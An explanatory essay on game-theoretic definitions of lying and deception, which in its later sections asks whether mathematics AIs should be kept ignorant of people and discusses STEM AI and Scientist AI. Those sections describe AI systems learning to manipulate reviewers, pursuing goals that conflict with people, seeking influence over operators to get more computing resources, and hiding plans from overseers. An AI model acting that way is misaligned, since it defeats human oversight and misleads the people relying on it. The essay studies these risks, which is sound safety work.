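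If the law punishes only untruth, the manager reports the prescribed figure plus a fixed exaggeration. Investors can subtract the exaggeration but not the error that the rules introduce into the figure. A harsher penalty reduces the exaggeration but gives investors no more information.

If the law also punishes false impressions, the manager starts to correct for the error in the rules by departing from the prescribed figure. The report becomes more informative, so investors pay more attention to it. Because each extra dollar in the report now raises their opinion by more, the manager exaggerates more.

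To put numbers on this, let c be the strength of the penalty for untruth and e the strength of the penalty for false impressions. Suppose that the manager knows the company's value exactly, and that this value and the error in the rules each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's equilibrium, the amount β by which investors' estimate rises when the report rises by 1 is the positive solution of

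$$e\beta^2 - (e - 2c)\beta - c = 0$$

and the average exaggeration is β/c. Their formulas give these results:

| Penalty for untruth (c) | Penalty for false impressions (e) | Average exaggeration | Share of investors' uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% |

Keeping the penalty for false impressions while shrinking the penalty for untruth toward zero would let investors learn almost everything, but the manager's exaggeration and losses would grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that, with these two penalties, the way to get nearly full information with the smallest losses is to punish false impressions very heavily and untruth moderately. A law can do better still if it punishes reports that are both untrue and misleading most severely, and punishes untruths that mislead nobody more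 lightly. With the right balance, investors learn nearly everything and the manager's expected losses almost disappear.

These results assume that investors know how much exaggeration to expect. Predictable exaggeration then creates no false impression, so the manager incurs no penalty for false impressions. A credulous investor would take the figures literally. With a penalty of 1 for untruth and 10 for false impressions, this investor would overvalue the company by 0.91 on average, while rational investors would learn almost everything. With the penalties reversed, she would overvalue it by only 0.05, but rational investors would be left with nearly half of their uncertainty.

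## Can an audience that reasons correctly be deceived?

When half the sellers of bad cars lie, a buyer who is told that a car is good correctly gives it a 57 percent chance of being good, yet some buyers still pay $4,000 for a worthless car. According to Sobel, the sellers deceived those buyers, but under the definition that Kartik and colleagues use, the sellers deceived nobody. Both sides would agree about what happens in this market and disagree only about the standard for judging the buyer's belief.

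### Lies and deceptive messages

Sobel's definition of a lie requires only a shared language. Each message has an accepted meaning, which is a set of possible states, and the message is a lie if the sender believes that the true state is not in that set. An engineer who knows that a repair costs $300,000 lies if he says "at most $260,000". If he says "somewhere between nothing and a million dollars", he tells the truth but not the whole truth. A message can be a lie under this definition even if it doesn't fool the listener.

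Many philosophers add that a liar must intend to deceive. Sobel leaves intention out, and he cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay in support. They wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether he meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

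Deception, in contrast, depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Let μ(· | m) stand for her probabilities for the various states after message m. If the true state is θ, Sobel calls m *deceptive* when the sender could have sent another message n, one that leaves her thinking θ is possible, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1, \quad \rho(\theta) = 0$$

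Here ρ is a belief that assigns the true state zero probability. The formula means that her beliefs after m are a mixture of ρ and what she would have believed after n. Equivalently, hearing m instead of n lowers the probability of the true state relative to at least one false state and raises it relative to none.

For the owner of a bad car, m is "good" and n is "bad". The buyer would have been certain that the car was bad if she had heard "bad". After hearing "good", she thinks it is bad with probability 3/7, so her belief is a weighted average of the accurate belief, with weight 3/7, and certainty that the car is good, with weight 4/7. The message is therefore deceptive, with p equal to 3/7.

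A message is *strongly deceptive* if some other message would have moved her beliefs straight toward the truth:

$$\mu(\cdot \mid n) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid m) + (1-p)\,I_\theta$$

where I_θ is certainty that the state is θ, and the two messages lead to different beliefs. With only two states, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive. With three, the definitions can differ. Suppose that a car may be good, fair or bad, and is in fact bad. One message leaves the buyer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these states, and another would have left her with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The message that was sent is deceptive, but not strongly, because moving straight toward the truth would have lowered the probability of "fair" as well.

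These definitions compare a message with the sender's other options and ignore what the receiver believed beforehand. Sobel considered using the receiver's prior as the baseline but rejected it, because a message could then count as deceptive even if she would have believed the same thing whatever the sender said. Under Sobel's definition, a sender can't deceive a receiver who ignores him, and a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deceiving.

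Deception in this sense doesn't require falsehood, or even words. Sobel classifies the smuggler's first trip on the main road as strongly deceptive, because taking the back road would have shown the guard what kind of smuggler he was. The hostile adviser deceives the investor with an accurate tip about a small investment, which he gives so that he can profit from a false tip about a large one.

### What the sender has to know

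Sobel says that deception requires a "theory of mind" and lying does not. To lie, an engineer needs to know only what the repair costs and what his words mean. To predict whether adding $240,000 to the figure will deceive the council, he also needs to know how much the council will subtract. If he is wrong about that, his attempt to deceive may fail.

The model's theory of mind is only a function that gives the receiver's probabilities after each message, without describing how she arrives at them. Sobel remarks that, in the smuggler's case, the source of the guard's mistaken beliefs matters less than the smuggler's understanding of them. A system that had learned only mathematics could represent such a function, but it could not determine from mathematics alone which function describes a real guard.

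### Damage and bluffs

A message is *damaging* if, given the true state, another available message would have led the receiver to do something better for herself. The buyer who hears "good" pays $4,000 for a worthless car, and she would have paid nothing if the seller had said "bad". The seller does not have to profit from the lie. If a court fines him $4,000 for it, he ends up with nothing, as he would have by telling the truth, but he has still deceived and damaged her.

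A message can be damaging without being deceptive. When the bridge needs $300,000 of repairs, the engineer with a bias of $120,000 truthfully reports that the cost is more than $260,000, and the council spends $630,000, which is $330,000 too much. If he had reported the lower range, it would have spent $130,000, only $170,000 too little. The lower report would lead to a smaller error for any repair that costs between $260,000 and $380,000. But that report would have ruled out the true cost, so it would not have given the council more accurate beliefs in Sobel's sense.

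This odd result arises because the formula treats all false states alike. Under it, believing that a $300,000 repair costs $310,000 is just as wrong as believing that it costs $1 million. Sobel suggests that where states have a natural order, a definition based on distance from the truth could make more sense. The council can avoid the damage only by ignoring the engineer, which would more than double its average loss.

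Sobel proves that a strongly deceptive message harms the receiver, whatever her preferences, if it changes which actions are best for her. For messages that are deceptive but not strongly so, he proves a weaker link between deception and harm, and only for receivers who have one right action in each state and get nothing from any other.

Sobel also defines a *charade* as behavior that the sender would change if the receiver already knew the truth, and a *bluff* as a charade that is also deceptive. In Spence's job market, the able applicants' schooling is a charade because they would skip it if employers could see their ability, but it isn't a bluff because it shows employers the truth. The fined car seller does bluff, because if the buyer knew that his car was bad, calling it good would only cost him $4,000. Surprisingly, cheap talk never contains a bluff under this definition, because when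 words are free, a sender whose listener already knew the truth would gain nothing by changing them.

A simple version of poker shows how bluffing can persist even when both players reason perfectly. Each player has put $1 in the pot. The first player looks at his hand, which is equally likely to be strong or weak, and may bet another dollar. If he doesn't bet, he wins the pot with a strong hand and loses it with a weak one. If he bets, the second player can give up the pot or match the bet. If she matches it, he wins with a strong hand and loses with a weak one.

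In equilibrium, he always bets with a strong hand and bets one time in three with a weak one. A bet therefore lowers her probability that his hand is weak from 1/2 to 1/4. She matches the bet two times in three. When his hand is weak, the bet is deceptive, because not betting would have revealed the weakness. It is also a charade, because he would never bet on a weak hand if she could see it.

Yet on average this bluff costs her nothing. She wins $3 when she matches it and nothing when she gives up, for an average of $2, and she would have won the same $2 if he hadn't bet. This holds whenever one player's gain is the other's loss and the bluffer is indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing.

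### False beliefs in the narrow sense

Kartik and colleagues define deception as inducing and exploiting false beliefs. As Sobel reads them, a belief is false only if it conflicts with the prior and the sender's strategy. The car buyer's belief of 57 percent follows from both by Bayes' rule, so it isn't false, and neither is any other belief formed on the path of an equilibrium. Kartik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to poker, where the bluffer exploits a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect.

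The narrow definition is useful for deciding whom to warn. If a consumer group announced that half the sellers of bad cars lie, a credulous buyer would learn something important, but a rational buyer would already know it. However, the definition can't distinguish this market from one where every seller is honest, because rational buyers have correct beliefs in both. To describe what the lying sellers did, we need to compare what they said with what they knew, as Sobel does.

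The US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement combines parts of both approaches. Under the statement, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a consumer who is acting reasonably and has a material effect on her. Leaving information out can be enough. Sobel notes that his concept of damage meets all three conditions. He adds that "reasonable" could mean either credulous or fully rational, and that whether a practice counts as deceptive will depend on which meaning regulators use.

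### Signals without minds

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Presumably they don't reason about what the males believe. To cover such cases, many researchers define deception by the deceiver's benefit instead of its intention. Females that get a meal this way leave more offspring that flash the same way, which helps explain why males keep flying to them.

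In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception formally in roughly this way. A signal misinforms the receiver if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misinforming signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense, compared with how each would have done if the receiver had known the truth.

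The philosophers Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea but argue that this version of it covers too much. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the ball is actually under the second, you now give a false state a higher probability than before, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. They do not require the signal to leave the receiver worse off, so white lies can count as deceptive. They do require the sender's benefit to explain why the signal keeps occurring.

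Their amendment has an awkward result for the fireflies. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack M. Davis illustrates it with a male approaching a patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. When the first predator copies the mating flash, the probability the male assigns to a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, which is clearly misleading. Later generations of males adapt and take a flash to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A flash that lures one of these males to his death therefore doubles the probability he assigns to a predator, from 1/6 to 1/3.

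Fallis and Lewis accepted that the flash is then sneaky but not deceptive. They later changed their minds in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, which proposes a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead. Davis cites a related idea from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests. On this view, a flash means "a mate is here" and is false when a predator sends it, however often predators do so.

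Others focus on the function of the behavior. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, hold that a trait is deceptive if its function is to cause the same mental representation that the thing it copies would cause, but with false content. This covers stick insects, which resemble twigs and need not send any signal. Krstić argues in *Functional analysis of human deception* that people, too, can deceive without intending to, if the function of their behavior is to mislead. If these philosophers are right, Sobel's theory of mind is necessary for planning a deception but not for carrying one out. Selection, or any process that makes rewarded signals more frequent, can take its place.

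Whether an audience counts as deceived can also depend on how accuracy is measured. A reader commenting on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a person looking for something that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses point the right way and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is to the north and a hostile witness says "south", the searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but her probability for south rises to 2/3, so she walks the wrong way.

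Her beliefs become more accurate by a logarithmic measure, which depends only on the probability of the true state. They become less accurate by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all four directions and rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between these measures. Under Sobel's definition, "south" is clearly deceptive, because the witness could have said "north", which would have given the truth a probability of 2/3.

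### A fair agreement with deceptive signals

Skyrms's main example is a game with three states. Fallis and Lewis retell it with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each with probability 1/3. A female gives a call, and the male then chooses where they mate. The table shows the female's payoff followed by the male's.

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
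| **Terrestrial** | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| **Amphibious** | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| **Aquatic** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females share a call and aquatic females have their own. A male who hears the shared call expects a payoff of 5 from either dry land or water and is sure of 8 on the beach, so he goes to the beach. Skyrms counts the shared call as deceptive. When an amphibious female uses it, the male's probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Fallis and Lewis disagree, because the call only rules out a false state, as lifting the empty cup did.

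They find real deception in another equilibrium of the same game. Terrestrial females give call 1 seven times in nine and call 2 otherwise, amphibious females give call 1 two times in nine and call 2 otherwise, and aquatic females give call 3. When an amphibious female gives call 1, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The call misleads him even though he knows how often each type uses each call. By Sobel's definitions the message is strongly deceptive, because call 2 would have moved his beliefs straight toward the truth. It is also damaging, because call 3, which normally means an aquatic female, would have sent him to the water, where he would have got 10 instead of 8. Call 2 would have sent him to the beach, as call 1 does.

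Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), uses the game to argue that such definitions can condemn a fair arrangement. His counterexample goes as follows:

1. If the females get their way, as in the equilibrium with a shared call, they average 10 and the males 8.67. If the males always learn what they need to know, the females average 4.67 and the males 10.
2. A team that wanted to respect both interests equally might choose the midpoint, where the females average 7.33 and the males 9.33.
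3. Three calls can achieve this. Terrestrial females give call 1 with probability 0.3 and call 3 with probability 0.7. Amphibious females give call 2 with probability 0.7 and call 3 with probability 0.3. Aquatic females always give call 2. Males respond to the calls by going to dry land, water and the beach, in that order.
4. When an amphibious female gives call 3, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.30. She gets 10 where the truth would have got her 2, and he gets 8 where he could have had 10.

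Call 3 is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Martínez checked three standard measures of accuracy, and the call misleads the male by all three, so the amendment by Fallis and Lewis doesn't remove the problem. He concludes that we should judge whole codes rather than single signals, because both parties care about how the whole code turns states into actions. He argues that if the female manipulates the male here, the male must manipulate her just as much by withholding the beach at other times.

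One reply is that deception and unfairness are different. The females could instead always reveal their type, while the males took terrestrial females to the beach 70 percent of the time and amphibious females 30 percent. Everyone would get the same average payoff, and no call would mislead anybody. The two arrangements are equally fair, but only one works by making the males' beliefs less accurate, and it seems reasonable to call that one deceptive.

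The fair code is also unstable. A terrestrial female gets 2 from call 1 and 10 from call 3, so she would do better to always give call 3, and an amphibious female has the same incentive. Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium produces any of his fair compromises. Something outside the game would have to enforce the agreement, so the example shows that deceptive signals can serve a cooperative plan, but not that self-interested senders would use them that way.

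Davis replied in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021) with the example of a health agency that advises the public against masks in order to save them for doctors. This advice may be unobjectionable if we judge it only by how well it turns states of the world into actions. Davis still wants to distinguish messages that help people see the facts relevant to their decisions from messages that control what they do. One commenter adds that the agency will lose credibility the next time it speaks, an effect that a single-round game leaves out.

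### Six cases

In the market where half the sellers have an inspection report, a seller whose car is worth 0.1 hides his report and gets a price of 0.414. Sobel counts this silence as deceptive because the seller could have revealed the truth. An uninformed seller whose car is also worth 0.1 stays silent and gets the same price, but he deceives nobody because he has nothing to reveal.

However, the buyer is better informed than she was with only her prior. Silence raises her probability that the car is worth less than 0.414 from 41 percent to 59 percent, which is closer to the truth. By Fallis and Lewis's standard, the silent seller leaves her partly uninformed but does not mislead her.

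The prosecutor's blood test is harder to classify because he doesn't know who is guilty. When an innocent person matches, the judge's probability of innocence falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the prosecutor chose the test because it would have this effect. The report is therefore deceptive under Fallis and Lewis's definition, although their games assume that the sender observes the state.

Sobel's basic model assumes this too, but when a sender is only partly informed, Sobel treats the messages as being about what the sender has observed. The prosecutor has observed a match and reports it, so he passes on everything he knows. He could have ordered the DNA test, but Sobel's definition compares the messages he could have sent, not the investigations he could have run. If the prosecutor knew who was guilty, and won his 60 convictions by proving the innocence of only 40 of the 70 innocent people, his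 silence about the other 30 would be deceptive, even though the judge's beliefs and verdicts would be the same in both cases.

An asterisk in the table marks a verdict that the authors themselves give for that kind of case. The other verdicts follow from their definitions. The column for Fallis and Lewis uses their original amendment.

| Case | Lie (Sobel) | Deceptive (Sobel) | Damaging (Sobel) | Deceptive (Kartik and colleagues) | Deceptive (Fallis and Lewis) |
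|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer exaggerates by an amount that the council subtracts | Yes* | No* | No* | No* | No |
| A seller hides a report that his car is worth 0.1 | No | Yes* | Yes | No* | No |
| An engineer whose repair costs $300,000 says "more than $260,000" | No* | No* | Yes* | No* | No |
| A prosecutor reports that an innocent person's blood matches | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A poker player bets on a weak hand | No* | Yes* | No, on average | No* | Yes* |
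| An analyst tells a credulous investor that a $50 share is worth $60 | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Yes |

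## Should an AI for mathematics be kept ignorant of people?

The smuggler beat the border guard because he knew how she drew conclusions from her records, which he couldn't have learned from mathematics. For similar reasons, some AI safety researchers would build systems for mathematics and engineering that learn as little as possible about people. Others expect a capable system to learn about people anyway. A third group thinks what a system knows about people matters less than whether it has anything to gain by misleading them.

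### When approval is good evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant argued for ignorance in 2019. They distinguish what people really want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after a short look. A *human model* represents those procedures, or other aspects of how people think and behave. For example, a program that accurately predicts whether people would approve or reject a given outcome is a human model.

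In their main example, a city wants an AI to design its transit system. Engineers first run the AI on data from invented cities, including some very odd ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. How much the city should trust the designs depends on whether the AI has a model of humans.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that half of the AI's designs are good and reviewers approve 95 percent of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, they might also approve 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve on average 47.5 good ones and 5 bad ones, so an approved design has about a 90 percent chance of being good. An AI that has learned what reviewers like can make its bad designs attractive too. If reviewers approve 80 percent of those, the chance falls to about 54 percent. The city then learns little from their approval,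 just as a car buyer learns little from the word "good" when most sellers of bad cars use it too.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student who studies the subject gets a score that reflects what she knows. If she studies past exams instead, her score increasingly reflects how good she is at passing exams.

Keeping the AI ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem entirely. When reviewers find a flaw, the engineers change the AI and try again, so the process favors designs that get past the reviewers. Suppose only 10 designs in 100 are good. Reviewers as skilled as before will approve, on average, 9.5 good designs and 9 bad ones, so a team that keeps trying until something passes will end up with a bad design almost half the time. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside an AI that uses a human model, because it acts less often.

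Mathematical work can be audited with much less reliance on human judgment. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a formal proof, and a sound one rejects any false step, however persuasive the system that wrote it. But people still have to judge whether the theorem matches what they meant to prove, and a model of people could help a system exploit their mistakes in that judgment.

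### One bug away from manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about errors in building the system. In a toy example, a bug reverses the sign of the objective, so the system minimizes what it should maximize. A system meant to solve puzzles would then be bad at puzzles, but one meant to give people what they want would use its model of their preferences to work against them.

"Thoughts on Human Models" describes human modeling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". The prosecutor in the Bayesian persuasion example, for instance, had to know the judge's threshold for conviction to choose his blood test. A program that predicts her verdicts, perhaps to help the court plan its calendar, would have to represent that threshold or something equivalent. Only a small change would be needed for the program to use it to design the test.

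This is an argument about how much a mistake could cost, and it doesn't require the system to have bad intentions from the start.

### Watching for thoughts about people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine its internal workings, to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. Without complex models of human behavior, the model would be much less able to trick people.

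Ignorance could also make monitoring easier. A system that advises negotiators has to predict how people will react, so its overseers must distinguish honest prediction from planning to manipulate, even though both draw on the same knowledge. A system that proves theorems doesn't need to predict people's reactions, so its overseers can treat any reasoning about people as a warning sign without working out its purpose. This may be a better argument for ignorance than the claim that an ignorant system couldn't manipulate anyone, because it still applies if the system picks up some knowledge of people.

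Hubinger doesn't think the training problems themselves make the system safe, because in the limit the best STEM systems would probably have goals that set them against people. Keeping a system's reasoning inside its permitted subjects isn't quite enough either, since it could build other models that reason about the outside world. Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or they could ensure that any such search judges each answer by a fixed standard and ignores its later consequences. The hope is that both are easier to enforce in a system that doesn't model people, because modeling an agent may make a system more like one.

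### How a system could learn about people anyway

If developers found the part of a system that handles manipulation and switched it off, the system would still need a general ability to learn skills nobody had planned for, such as repairing a machine that hasn't been invented yet. It could use that ability to relearn manipulation from scratch.

An AI for mathematics would also have a reason to learn about people if it had goals beyond the problem in front of it. A theorem prover could search further with more computers, and its operators decide how many it gets, so learning what persuades them could help it prove more theorems. Influence over people helps with almost any goal, so this argument applies even if the developers chose a good one.

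But the argument assumes that the system has such goals and can observe people well enough to learn from them. It is also stronger for more capable systems, so someone could accept it for a system far beyond human ability and still expect ignorance to help with one only somewhat better than people at mathematics.

How soon a system learns about people depends partly on its tasks. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and the result of each game. Predicting human players' moves requires some knowledge of people, because a move may depend on what one player thought the other was planning. Predicting ordinary text requires more, since people constantly write about what other people think.

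Keeping a mathematics AI ignorant of people could at least give its overseers early warning of a harmful goal. A system that did not know anyone was watching would pursue such a goal openly, because hiding a plan requires some understanding of who might see it and how they would react. The overseers would waste this warning if they trained the system until the visible plotting stopped and then assumed that the goal was gone too.

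Some information about people will reach the AI whatever its developers do, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. A transit system is for people, so it is hard to specify the task without describing them. They add that abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. Mathematics competition problems, for instance, usually have neat answers because somebody chose them that way. A system that learns to expect neat answers has learned something about people, though not nearly enough to deceive them.

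Game theory is a more serious problem for this plan, because it is mathematics about influencing others. A system trained on its theorems could treat whoever sets its problems as a receiver without knowing that the receiver is human. To exclude all reasoning that could help a system turn on its operators, developers would probably have to exclude reasoning about agents in general, including the models of Spence, Crawford and Sobel, and Kamenica and Gentzkow. Even that might not work, because a system powerful enough to be worth building has to decide how to divide its effort among many approaches to a problem, which is already a little like being an agent.

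### What overseers teach

Human oversight also makes it harder to keep the system ignorant of people, because their feedback contains information about them. If a proof checker scores each proof as valid or invalid, the scores reveal almost nothing about mathematicians. If mathematicians also grade the reasoning that led to the proof, the system can learn what they find clear or suspicious and what they overlook.

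Developers could reward results alone, but the system would then have to discover for itself how to reason, and it might arrive at methods that nobody understands or would have approved of. Overseers could correct such problems if the system learned from them, but it might then also learn to manipulate them.

Researchers who trust oversight tend to accept the first danger because they expect good oversight to catch manipulation. Those who favor keeping the AI ignorant of people reply that the dangers differ in kind and that far fewer researchers work on systems without human models, so both approaches are worth exploring. How much oversight adds to a system's knowledge of people depends on the task. In physics, feedback on reasoning could supply most of that knowledge, while in marketing it would add little because the work is already about people.

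### Whether an ignorant system would be useful

The other main objection is that an AI kept ignorant of people couldn't do enough. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can halve the number of behaviors a system has to choose among, so 20 such facts can narrow a million possibilities to one. The most useful systems will be those that take in the most of these facts, which means learning about people.

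Part of this objection doesn't apply to mathematics, because the statement of a theorem already settles what counts as a proof. Hubinger points out that solving some purely scientific problems, such as protein folding, could bring enormous economic and medical benefits. But Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is unclear how solving a technical problem, such as theorem proving, would lead to a better future. People would have to turn everything they wanted into precise tasks that don't refer to people, either alone or with help from other systems that don't model people.

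Hubinger notes that STEM AI can't help align other AI systems with human wishes, because its own safety depends on not thinking about humans. It might make matters worse by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no easier to control. One possible way around this is to use STEM AI for work such as whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), but Hubinger isn't sure that this is possible or would help.

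Competition adds to the problem. If other developers are building systems that can talk to customers and write advertisements, keeping a theorem prover ignorant of people protects them only from that prover. To protect people from the other systems as well, developers would have to agree not to build these more useful systems, or someone would have to use the theorem prover's results to make them safer.

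### Knowledge without a stake

Researchers at LawZero, an AI safety organization, want a system that understands deception very well but has no reason to deceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of this design, called Scientist AI. Its central component is a *predictor*, which answers questions by estimating how likely a statement is to be true.

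The predictor learns from text, but its design separates what people said from what is true. It would record an advertisement as "the seller claimed that the car is good", and treat "the car is good" as a separate statement that may be true or false. In the market where half the sellers of bad cars lie, a system that learned to imitate sellers would call 70 percent of cars good. A predictor that also had evidence of how the cars turned out would give a car described as good a 57 percent chance of being good, as a rational buyer would. To get this right, it would have to represent the sellers who lie, but it could do so without lying itself.

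Bengio and colleagues call the predictor *disinterested* because its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. The developers fix the data in advance and train the predictor to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. They don't select among versions by the effects of their answers. The predictor resembles a sender in a cheap-talk game who doesn't care what the receiver does. Such a sender has no reason either to mislead or to inform the receiver, so in Scientist AI the accuracy has to come from the training.

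An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals and limits the means. Planning happens in separate code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a planner that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and another layer compares them with fixed safety limits before letting the planner proceed.

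One objection is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. If it forecast that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward the predictor for this, because the results of its answers don't enter the training run that produced it. Developers may add those results to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary observations. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, the separate code chooses among them by explicit rules.

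A goal could also arise by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues answer this with a bound:

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

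Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality under stated assumptions and argue less formally that both numbers are small. Serious harm would require many separate underestimates of danger that fit together. If a harmful plan needed six of them, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all six would occur one time in a million. But a predictor with a hidden goal would make all six errors for the same reason, so they wouldn't be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that whatever causes the errors, the pattern is rare among predictors with the same training score, and nothing in the training is designed to favor it. The argument therefore depends on how rare such predictors are, which the inequality doesn't establish.

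A system's answers may also differ from what it represents internally. Bengio and colleagues propose building the predictor's explanations from plain statements, each with its own probability, and penalizing explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because some internal representations may have no equivalent in words.

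Their safety argument relies on the predictor's lack of a stake, which is meant to protect honest users, but it doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor. A fraudster could ask which of ten stories an elderly investor is most likely to believe, and an accurate answer would help him. The separate safety checks might block the question, but the predictor would have the knowledge to answer it. A system that had learned only mathematics would lack that knowledge, which offers some protection against dishonest users.

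### Three questions of fact

These researchers differ partly in what they value, such as how much usefulness they would give up for safety. But much of their disagreement depends on facts about AI systems and people:

- Can a system derive strategies for deception from mathematics alone? If it can, leaving out facts about people won't keep it from knowing what the hostile adviser or the prosecutor did, and developers would have to consider leaving out game theory too.
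- Do such strategies work on people when the system knows nothing about them? If they need a judge's threshold or an investor's credulity to succeed, ignorance protects people until the system can learn these things. If they work on almost any receiver, it protects very little.
- Does a system that knows the strategies use them? If it does so only when its training gives it something to gain, developers can let it learn about people and concentrate on how they train it. If such behavior can appear without any obvious reward, keeping the system ignorant becomes more valuable as a second line of defense.

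## Can deception strategies be worked out from mathematics alone?

The car seller, the biased engineer and the prosecutor all appear in published theorems, so an AI trained on mathematics might read about their strategies there. Even if its developers withheld those theorems, it might work the strategies out from the rules of a game. Poker programs have done this with no information about people. There is much less evidence that practice on mathematics problems makes a language model a better strategist.

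### What a filter would have to remove

Mathematicians count these models as part of mathematics. The Mathematics Subject Classification, which journals and databases use to sort papers, has separate entries for games with incomplete information and for signaling and communication in games. A library catalog lists *Games with Incomplete Information* (2020), an essay on repeated games, cheap talk and persuasion, under mathematics as well as economics and political science.

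Poker has been in the mathematical literature for longer. Kuhn solved a three-card game in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, published in a 1950 volume of the *Annals of Mathematics Studies*. In the same volume, John Nash and Lloyd Shapley solved a three-player game and remarked that poker had become a popular source of models for mathematicians. Billingham (2017) continued this work in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, which the preprint server arXiv files under optimization and control, a mathematics category.

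Some of these papers give formulas that a system could apply without understanding why they work. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* considers a player who may bet $1 when the pot holds K dollars and who seems to have the winning hand with probability P. If his hand is in fact weak, he should bluff with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+K} \times \frac{P}{1-P}$$

and his opponent should match the bet with probability K/(1 + K). With $2 in the pot and an even chance of a strong hand, he bluffs one time in three and she matches two times in three, as in the simple poker game with strong and weak hands.

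Subject labels would be a poor guide for a filter. One server files Billingham's poker paper under mathematics and *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) under theoretical economics, though both study games in which one player knows something the other doesn't. The contents page of Sobel's article on signaling games lists applications to advertising, pricing, bargaining, finance, biology and political science, and writing on any of these could also contain the models. Even the reference list in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) points to a paper on playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, with language models.

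Even a perfect filter would leave in the mathematical tools needed to work out these strategies. The prosecutor can choose his blood test by solving a linear program in two unknowns, and the used-car buyer needs only Bayes' rule. A mathematics AI trained without linear programming or conditional probability would be of little use.

### Three-card poker

Kuhn's game shows that a system can derive a bluff from very little information. Each of two players puts $1 in the pot and draws a card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player may bet another dollar or pass. If he bets, the second player either matches the bet or gives up the pot. If he passes, the second player may bet or pass, and if she bets, he either matches the bet or gives up the pot. If nobody gives up, the higher card wins.

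A player should always match a bet when holding the 3 and never when holding the 1. The choice is harder for a second player who holds the 2 and sees a bet, because her opponent could have either the 1 or the 3. If she gives up, she loses the $1 she put in. If she matches, she ends up $2 ahead against the 1 and $2 behind against the 3.

Suppose he bets the 1 with probability α and the 3 with probability γ. Matching and giving up are equally good for her when

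$$\frac{2\alpha - 2\gamma}{\alpha + \gamma} = -1, \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{3}$$

He therefore bets the worst card one third as often as the best. If he bluffed more often than that, she would match every time she held the 2, and his bluffs would lose $2 when passing would have lost $1. If he bluffed less often, she would always give up the 2, and he could gain by bluffing more.

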